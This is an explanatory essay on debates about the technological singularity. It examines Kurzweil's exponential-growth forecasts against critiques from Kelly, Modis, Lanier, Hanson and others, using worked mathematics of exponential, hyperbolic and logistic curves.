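# Disputes among futurists about the technological singularity: Kevin Kelly, Ben Goertzel and the case against exponential-progress claims

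## What singularity proponents claim and which parts their critics dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change so fast and deep that life beyond it is hard to foresee. Writers on the future borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. The best-known proponent, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. Some people in the AI industry now speak of the singularity as already happening. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity".

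Many of the objections come from people who share most of this outlook. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, doubts the singularity as an event. But in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he thought it very possible that an intelligence beyond ours would emerge by 2045 or long before. Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability), is not a sceptic of the singularity. In 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he still accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029. He disputes how AI will reach that point and how long the next step will take.

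### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest of the arguments comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

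Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the date Good predicted, but his argument didn't depend on the date. Its weakness is that Good showed such a machine could make a better one, but not how long each round of design would take or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability, the sequence slows down and there is no explosion. Much of the later dispute over self-improving AI is about these two questions.

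Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its present name. Max More, a philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute, credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularizing the term in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. The essay most people cite is Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), from a symposium that NASA sponsored in March of that year. In it, Vinge quoted a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

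Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that become aware, networks that become aware together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He concluded from the steady improvement of hardware that one of these would succeed within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

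Vinge argued by analogy that change would be rapid afterwards. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of animals, whereas people can run what-if experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. In remarks he later added to the essay, Vinge distinguished two speeds of takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task). A hard takeoff would last a few hundred hours, and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century.

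He also described how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within 10 to 40 years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than usually assumed. If so, computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap. Vinge thought the stronger objection was that engineers might build the hardware but never learn to organise it into a mind. Jaron Lanier and Paul Allen later made versions of this argument.

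Kurzweil's account is broader and relies much more on charts. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, which Kurzweil illustrates with lily pads that keep doubling on a pond. They cover less than one per cent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. He expects people to merge with their machines and to live as long as they want.

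In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He does not use the term to mean that anything becomes infinite.

Kurzweil bases his 2045 date for the singularity on a calculation about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives the steps. He estimates the combined processing of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would buy a billion times 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, computations per second each year, roughly matching all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second,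 so the same annual spending would add about a billion times the processing of all living human brains.

AI Impacts could find no reason to set the threshold at a billion rather than one, or to expect that the machines of the early 2030s would leave the world recognisable while those of the mid-2040s would transform it. It suggested that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, which seems right. Even a reader who accepts every point on the hardware curve has to take the threshold on trust, so the 2045 date is much less certain than the hardware trend.

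Kurzweil acknowledged that his date for human-level AI depended on software as well as computing power. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, arguing that scanning tools were doubling in resolution every year and that working models followed soon after the data. Most current AI assistants are instead built on large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text. Goertzel told Shapira that the architecture of these models is not much like a brain's. He still gives Kurzweil credit for the date, because he reads the forecast as requiring only enough computing power for somebody to find software that worked, of whatever kind. Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

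### Four claims in one

Popular accounts tend to run these arguments together. Taken apart, they come to four claims:

1. Technology, above all information technology, improves exponentially.
2. The trend yields human-level AI by a date that one can name in advance.
3. Such AI quickly improves itself, or designs better successors, until it is superintelligent.
4. Superintelligence then quickly solves problems that have defeated people, such as ageing.

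Good's argument relies only on the claim about self-improvement. It would still work if computers had stopped getting cheaper in 1970, as long as somebody built the first machine. Vinge used the hardware trend mainly to estimate a date. In 1998 he summarized his position in two points, which Hanson posted to an email list (*Singularity*, 1998): superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and the progress that follows it will be harder to understand than any in the past. He didn't specify what the resulting world would be like, and his summary doesn't include cures for ageing.

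With Kurzweil the balance is nearly the reverse, which annoyed some of Vinge's admirers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that what Kurzweil called the singularity was just the ordinary progress of technology. Yudkowsky had once asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil replied that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". (Moore's law is the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors on a chip at a regular pace.) An opponent's memory of a conversation may be unreliable, but the calculation behind Kurzweil's 2045 date supports this one. It extends the old price trend past the arrival of human-level AI and allows for no jump when machines start to do the designing.

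The four claims partly depend on one another. If the trends flatten, forecasts that extrapolate them lose their basis, though a new idea could still produce human-level AI at some unknown date. If human-level AI arrives on schedule, it may still improve itself only slowly. A superintelligence might also exist for years before it cured any disease, because cells would still grow and patients would still age at their own pace. Kelly expects something close to this last possibility.

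### The dissenters

Most of these people knew or at least read one another. In the 1990s they met mainly on the email list of the Extropians, a movement around More's Extropy Institute that looked forward to longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. Goertzel told Shapira that the list was split into two camps. The larger one thought that people, with some upgrades, would go on running the world. The smaller one, perhaps a tenth of the members, thought it obvious that human intelligence was nowhere near the physical limit. Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to the smaller camp, which gave rise to a second list called SL4, or "Shock Level Four", for people whom no future could shock.

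The economist Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people, including Kelly, More and Good, to comment on Vinge. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument on the list followed. From 2006 the Singularity Summits hosted such discussions in lecture halls, and around then Goertzel began giving talks under the title "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". *Wired* had already reached a wider public in 2000, when it printed a warning about self-replicating technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy and an attack by Lanier on the whole style of thought.

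In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium in 2006, Kelly denied that a singularity was the best explanation of the change that computers and the web were bringing, partly because he could find no special moment on an exponential chart. Two years later he questioned how much a superintelligence could do, writing that "not much" would happen the day after one appeared, although he agreed that it would speed up science. Goertzel accepts all four claims. On the third, he expects faster progress than Kurzweil does, with AI going from human level to well beyond it in months.

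Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, disputes the growth curves, which he expects to level off into S-curves. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, grants that hardware has improved at an extraordinary rate but argues that software has not kept up. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's belief that scientific understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

In 1998, More had no doubt that people would one day build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would immediately become superintelligent. He doubted even more that a superintelligence could transform a world of slow-moving institutions overnight. He was still writing on the subject in 2025, when he published the essay "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*.

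Hanson is harder to classify as a proponent or a critic. He objected to Vinge that engineers' tools had been getting smarter for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too. But Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also argued from long-run economic history that the world might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. A later article under his name predicted an upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson then explained on his blog that this was too bold, and that in the last draft he submitted he had written that an upheaval "may" come and might be "just as dramatic".

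The table gives each writer's position in the statements described here. A dash means that the writer's main objection lies elsewhere.

| | Exponential progress | Human-level AI by a set date | Quick self-improvement | Quick solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Doubts that the curve marks a special moment | Accepts as very possible by 2045 | Doubts | Rejects |
| Goertzel | Accepts | Accepts 2029, give or take a few years | Accepts, and expects it sooner than Kurzweil | Accepts |
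| Modis | Rejects | — | — | — |
| Lanier | Accepts for hardware, rejects for software | Doubts | Doubts | — |
| More | Accepts | Accepts the AI, sets no date | Doubts | Doubts |
| Hanson | Accepts, with rare jumps to faster growth | Expects new kinds of mind within a century or so | Doubts | Doubts |
| Allen | Rejects for knowledge of the brain | Doubts | — | — |

These objections dispute different parts of the case for the singularity. If Modis is right about the curves, the trend that Goertzel relies on for the 2029 date will not continue. More and Kelly could be right even if every curve on Kurzweil's charts continued to 2045, because they question how much a very capable machine could do when the world around it moves more slowly than its thinking.

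## Whether an exponential curve contains a special moment

In "The Singularity Is Always Near", a 2006 essay for The Technium, Kelly also accepted that Kurzweil had shown exponential acceleration in fields as different as genomics, telecommunications and commerce. But he objected that such a curve has no point where a singularity could sit. On ordinary axes, an exponential looks nearly flat for most of the chart and steep at the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. It is easy to mistake the steep part for an event that is about to happen. Somebody who drew the chart a century ago would have seen the same steep rise just ahead, and Kelly thought that people in the year 3006 would see it too.

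Philip Winston illustrated the point with graphs, which Kelly added to the essay in an update. In the first, the curve of progress appears to turn vertical thirty years ahead. Winston then extended the same curve by ten years. Because the vertical axis now has to cover far larger values, the stretch that looked vertical lies almost flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. Each further decade has the same effect. The last graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, and the curve becomes a straight line with no steep part. Kelly concluded that if any point on the curve can be the singularity, the word is meaningless.

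Kelly gave more weight to another objection in the same essay, that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. Of the two objections, readers can check only the chart argument with pencil and paper.

### Moving along the curve

An exponential has the form x(t) = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount, k the growth rate and t the time. Somebody who looks at it s years later sees

x(t + s) = x₀·e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks)·x(t)

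A quantity x that grows exponentially at a constant rate k increases by the same factor, e^(ks), over any period of s years. If it doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold every ten years. A chart of one decade therefore matches a chart of the previous decade exactly if its vertical axis uses units 1,024 times as large, and without labels on the axis, nobody could tell which decade a piece of the curve came from. The slope keeps rising, but in proportion to x (dx/dt = kx), so the percentage growth each year stays the same.

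Kelly is therefore right about the mathematics, which is awkward for some of Kurzweil's language. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, available online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The position of such a knee depends on how the chart is drawn. For example, a square chart could show ten years of a quantity that doubles every year, with the final value at the top edge. If the knee is the point where the line reaches 45 degrees, it comes shortly after year 7. On a chart of twenty years of the same growth, scaled the same way, the knee comes shortly after year 16, and the value at year 7 is less than a thousandth of the way up.

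The same chapter describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. A pure exponential has no such phase, because where the curve starts to look vertical depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil plainly knew the mathematics, since he added that growth rates would remain finite and that there would be no discontinuity. He therefore needed a criterion other than steepness to distinguish the singularity, and he offered one in his reply to Kelly.

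### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", the chart that caused most of the dispute, is more complicated. It plots major events in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall along a reasonably straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

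Kevin Drum, a blogger for an American political magazine, thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but he noticed that the line stopped about thirty years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) he drew it on to the previous month and found that major, world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He was 46, he wrote, and wanted to know what had happened to them. Kelly borrowed the extended chart and went further. Benjamin Franklin, he argued, could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and found the singularity due in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but anybody alive at the time would do.)

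To see where the effect comes from, suppose that major events happened in the years 1000, 1900, 1990 and 1999.

| Year of event | Years until next event | Years before 2000 | Years before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| 1900 | 90 | 100 | 130 |
| 1990 | 9 | 10 | 40 |
| 1999 | — | 1 | 31 |

On a chart drawn in 2000, each event is ten times closer to the present than the one before, and the wait for the next event is ten times shorter. With both axes logarithmic, the events form a straight line. On a chart of the same history drawn in 2030, the line bends sharply downwards. The first tenfold drop in waiting time goes with an eightfold drop in distance from the present, the second goes with a drop of only about threefold, and the last two events are close together, at 40 and 31 years ago.

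Extending the straight version shows the problem Drum encountered. The next waits would be 0.9 years, 0.09 years, 0.009 years and so on, which add up to exactly one year, so infinitely many major events would have to fit between 1999 and 2000. The line heads for infinity at whatever date the person drawing it counted back from, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero and cannot show anything after that date.

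Franklin's case also works if the example includes two earlier events, 10,000 and 100,000 years before 2000. Someone drawing the chart in 1900 would plot waits of 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years at distances of 99,900, 9,900 and 900 years. These points fall on nearly the same straight line, but it now points to 1900.

Kelly overstated the result, though, when he wrote that any graph with two logarithmic axes will have a singularity at time zero. If major events had come at even intervals throughout history, the waits between them would all be equal and the line would be flat. The chart can therefore show whether history speeds up, but only if the list of events is fair, which is hard to guarantee. People remember and record recent events in more detail than remote ones, and that alone would shorten the waits towards the present. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia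 Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, to answer the suspicion that he had picked convenient events. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual compilers but not a bias they all share.

Kelly also mistook the straight line on this chart for exponential growth, which matters for the rest of the argument. Exponential growth forms a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. When the time axis is also logarithmic, a straight line like this one represents growth faster than any exponential, with the waits between events shrinking in proportion to the time left before a particular moment. That moment would be special, but the chart's author chooses it by deciding when to draw the chart.

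### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Drum by email in 2005 and Kelly at more length in May 2006. He began with his event-horizon metaphor. Since nothing at the horizon is infinite, Kurzweil wrote, "discussions of infinity are not relevant", and people can still reason about what lies beyond it. This doesn't quite answer Kelly, who had also asked where on the curve the boundary lies. A black hole's mass determines where its event horizon is, but the formula for an exponential doesn't determine any such point, so locating the horizon on the curve still requires some outside fact.

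His second point was that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". A forecaster may extend a straight line when the time axis is linear and the vertical axis is logarithmic, but only after checking that the growth has room to continue. Modis and others think the trends will not meet that condition. Extending a line makes no sense when the time axis is logarithmic, and he had told Drum that such an axis cannot go into the future at all. He said the chart was meant to show that change had accelerated in the past.

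Kurzweil is right, as the example above shows, but his admission means that a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" cannot count down to anything. The version he does allow gives much less extreme numbers than Drum's. In his book, the rate of major technical change doubles every decade. The wait after the personal computer, which came about thirty years before Drum's post, was fourteen years. Three halvings reduce that to a little under two years by 2005, and two more reduce it to about five months by the mid-2020s. Five months between inventions on the scale of the web is still a startling claim, but people can try to check it, and the line never reaches zero.

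In his third and most important point, Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that at some level smooth growth transforms society. His example was the Arpanet, the network from which the internet grew. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million. These two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed the way much of the world lived and worked.

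Kelly's argument doesn't touch this. In Kurzweil's own story of the lily pads, the doubling has no special day, but the pond has an edge, and the day when the pads reach it is special for the fish. If X is the level at which a quantity starts to matter, an exponential reaches it after

t = (1/k)·ln(X/x₀)

and this date stays put. An observer in 1800 and one in 2006 who agreed on the curve and on X would calculate the same year. Kelly's singularity recedes as the observer moves because he defined it by how steep the curve looks from where the observer stands. A threshold in effects has no such defect.

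The threshold does have to come from somewhere other than the curve, however. Nobody could have learned from the Arpanet's growth alone that tens of millions of nodes was the level that mattered. The same goes for the threshold behind Kurzweil's date of 2045, a billion times the processing of all human brains. Because the formula is logarithmic, even a large error in the threshold changes the date little. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves it by only ten years. But the logarithm doesn't help if the formula measures the wrong thing. If the transformation depends on software, or on laboratories and factories, the date at which computing reaches any given level may have little to do with it.

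There may also be many thresholds instead of one. Email, online shops and video each became practical at a different network size and speed, and the internet's effects arrived over decades. Kurzweil closed his reply by agreeing that the singularity "is not a discrete event", so he and Kelly disagree about less than the titles of their essays suggest. They still differ on whether the coming decades will stand out from earlier ones as sharply as Kurzweil expects, and a growth curve alone can't settle that.

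Kelly has since conceded much of this point and no longer takes his chart argument to rule out an abrupt change. After he republished the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that it dealt only with rates of change. In a phase transition, the reader wrote, the rules shift abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. (Water that cools at a steady rate still freezes at a definite temperature.) Kelly replied that the reader was right, admitted that he had conflated the phase transition with the intelligence explosion that might lead to it, and agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now".

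### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

The argument also depends on the growth being exponential, and some growth is faster. In exponential growth the increase is proportional to the amount, dx/dt = kx. Suppose instead that it is proportional to the square of the amount:

dx/dt = kx²

(The constant k is measured in different units here.) Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, and therefore

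x(t) = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

The denominator falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), so the formula goes to infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, in which, unlike exponential growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into a century. An exponential with a 50-year doubling time only quadruples in that century.

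Kelly's argument fails for a curve of this kind. The doubling time at any moment is exactly half the time remaining until the singularity, so observers who measure it can calculate the same date even if they live centuries apart. Someone like Franklin, measuring in 1800, would not have concluded that the singularity was due that year.

The date predicted by the best-known forecast based on hyperbolic growth arrived in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed in *Doomsday* that populations whose members can communicate may become more productive as they grow, whereas growth in other species leads to competition for food. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was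 a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the equation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The forecast's doubling times follow the pattern the formula requires. They were about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, each roughly half of the time then left, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). The prediction did well for three decades. Population began to fall behind it around 1993, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, which puts the predicted figure for 2020 at more than 25 billion. The actual population in October 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

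The demographer Dalkhat Ediev said in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the curve had matched the record extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall said the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as a timeless law. The curve failed because people started to have fewer children, and the feedback from population size to growth weakened. It would have had to weaken eventually anyway, since a population cannot keep doubling faster than women can carry children.

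People now fit the same kind of curve to AI. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post that calls itself "unhinged", fits a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress, including test scores and the intervals between major releases. Only one of the five curved towards a finite date, and from it the post derives a singularity timed to the millisecond. The joke resembles von Foerster's. A hyperbola will always give a date, so the forecast depends on whether anything in the world would keep the feedback going until then.

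Kurzweil's own claim falls between the two kinds of growth. According to Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of reprinted essays, computing performance for a given price doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950, and then about every year. He attributes this acceleration to investment, which increases as a technology becomes more useful. If the growth rate itself rises exponentially, performance eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date. Sliding along such a curve no longer just rescales it, because the doubling time identifies the date of each stretch. But Kelly can still apply his argument to the growth rate, since no year stands out as the one in which that rate took off.

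People also disagree about how strong the feedback in AI would be. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, a sceptic, pointed out in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for the university's centre for information technology policy (CITP), that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He thought that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In a second post, he used chess programs to suggest that feedback might be weak. Their inputs had improved exponentially, but their playing strength had risen only linearly. If designing better machines is like chess in this respect, each gain in a machine's intelligence adds less to its skill as a designer than the last, and machine intelligence grows at barely more than a steady pace.

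The equation dx/dt = k·x^p covers most of these cases. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is greater than 1, however slightly, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, and when p is less than 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one, so x appears on both sides of the equation, but Good gives no value for p. Felten's chess comparison is evidence that p is low, though it comes from a narrow game. Kelly's charts are not evidence about p, because he assumed from the start that it is 1.

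The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under Felten's first post, disputed the claim that such growth is almost unknown. He wrote that almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. He agreed that growth rates can't rise for ever and that progress would probably slow well before it met any fundamental limit. He thought the open question was whether there is room to reach growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year. At the 3 per cent a year that Felten used as an example, an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 100 per cent it doubles every year. Christiano thought most people would count a large enough rise in growth rates as a singularity, even if the curve never reached infinity.

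## Whether the measured trends continue or level off

Christiano's question of how much room growth has left applies to every chart in Kurzweil's book. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks there is very little. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth never stays exponential but follows an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

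In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson 2008), a sceptical review of Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that Kurzweil knows every exponential trend eventually levels off, but expects current trends to continue until they hit fundamental physical limits. So the two sides disagree about how high the ceilings are, and the early part of a curve contains almost no information about that.

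### Why early data cannot decide

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, assumes that growth is proportional both to the amount N already there and to the share of the ceiling M that is still unfilled:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

The solution is

N = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where a is the initial growth rate and t₀ the date at which N reaches half of M. Rabbits in a fenced field are a standard example. With plenty of grass they multiply by a constant percentage, which falls as the grass runs short.

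Well before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the exponential E = M·e^(a(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

N/E = 1 − N/M

The logistic therefore lies below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached. With a ceiling of 1,000, the numbers are:

| Logistic | Matching exponential | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 1% |
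| 100 | 111 | 10% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 900 | 9,000 | 90% |

(Modis's own table has a gap of 11.1 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling, because he divides by the logistic value instead of the exponential one.)

Real measurements often scatter by more than ten per cent, and fitting an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate hides part of any slowdown. In Modis's example of American oil, an exponential fits cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, so ninety years of good data did not reveal the ceiling. By 1951 the country had pumped about a fifth of the total that his logistic allows.

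Modis tried to estimate how much room for growth remains. He agrees with Kelly that an exponential has no "knee", so he redefined Kurzweil's term as the point when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He argued that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can have such effects, just as a seedling is still small enough for a rabbit to eat. In his examples the knee came at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a fourteenfold increase. But the estimate depends on this rule holding for technology, and it is hard to see why it should, since computers could transform offices and banks while still very far below what physics permits.

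Gordon Moore expected three more generations of chips, so Modis estimated that Moore's law would bring less than an eightfold increase from the level of about 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and its H100 had 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase that exceeds his limit. But doubling every two years would have given a thirty-twofold increase, so Modis was right that the pace would slow.

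### Better fits and successive curves

Modis also thought Kurzweil tested his exponentials too loosely. Kurzweil relied on correlation, which is perfect even between a nearly flat line and a nearly vertical one. Modis used chi-squared, which measures how far the data lie from the curve, so a lower score means a better fit. For American economic output, the logistic scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. He concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. The threefold difference is large, but the logistic can never fit worse than the exponential, because it has one more number to adjust and becomes an exponential when its ceiling is infinitely high.

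His forecasts have a mixed record. When AIDS was spreading exponentially in the United States, he fitted a logistic curve to the deaths up to 1988, with a ceiling of 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and the share levelled off near that figure by 1995. He thinks societies restrain runaway trends, often without anyone intending it, and cites American road deaths, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for some sixty years while the number of cars grew. His internet forecasts were much less accurate. In 2005 he put the American ceiling at 72 per cent of the population and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, before a later wave of growth. By 2025 about three-quarters of the world's people were online.

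Kurzweil's main answer is that one S-curve follows another. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each technology approached its limit, engineers switched to the next. American oil is a good, more recent example. Annual production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, as a logistic model predicts, until fracking raised it above the old record in 2018.

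Modis replied that the chain of small S-curves forms a large S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves, and Italian railways were built in three. In his model, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. A labourer who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could infer from this pattern that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted.

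Kurzweil takes shorter product generations as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign of exhaustion. Who is right depends on the height of the large curve, which the model doesn't give in advance. Modis's own fits to world population show how much the choice of data matters. His fit to the data from 1900 to 2009 gave a curve that is already flattening, but his fit to the whole period since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent.

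### Counting milestones and innovations

Modis and Kurzweil also drew different conclusions from the same history. Modis had collected 302 milestones from more than a dozen timelines, and Kurzweil used the data for a central chart in his book. Modis grouped the milestones into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledged that one timeline had arrived without dates, which he added himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third source was a biology professor's class assignment.

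To measure change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all 28 are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the wait that follows it. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone:

| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
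| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Under the exponential forecast, milestones would come every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. That hasn't happened, but it is weak evidence against Kurzweil because he rejected such extensions of the milestone chart. The logistic forecast also looks doubtful. Language models came into worldwide use from late 2022, a decade before Modis's next milestone was due, and many people would consider them comparable in importance to the internet.

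Which recent events count as milestones is a matter of judgement, and Modis saw that this weakens the exercise. An acquaintance told him he should have counted Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would. He acknowledged that people's better memory of recent events might explain all of the apparent acceleration.

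In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (Huebner 2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took about 7,200 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and has fallen since. He put the current rate at about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and projected a fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. American patents per head followed a similar pattern, with a peak in 1915.

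Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines and processes, where people hardly notice it. A historian's list may also undercount recent work whose importance nobody can yet judge, which is the opposite of the bias Modis worried about.

Dividing by population matters even more. A rate of seven innovations per billion people per year gives about 45 a year for the 6.5 billion people of 2005, but only about four for the roughly half-billion of 1600. Total innovation was therefore more than ten times higher in 2005, and Kurzweil's claim that technology accelerates depends on the total. Huebner's figures bear instead on whether each person's contribution is shrinking, and they are poor evidence even of that, because much of the added population lived in countries with few laboratories.

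### Whether software and science keep pace with hardware

In *One-Half of a Manifesto*, published in *Wired* in 2000, Lanier objected that software lags behind hardware. He argued that, if anything, Moore's law ran in reverse for software, since programs became slower and more bloated and used up the capacity that new chips added. He also thought large programs were so brittle that a small mistake could crash them, and joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to take over.

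Kurzweil answered with the example of speech recognition, a business he had worked in. In 1985 a program cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2000 one cost $50, recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. The improvement is real, but the later program also ran on a far faster computer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

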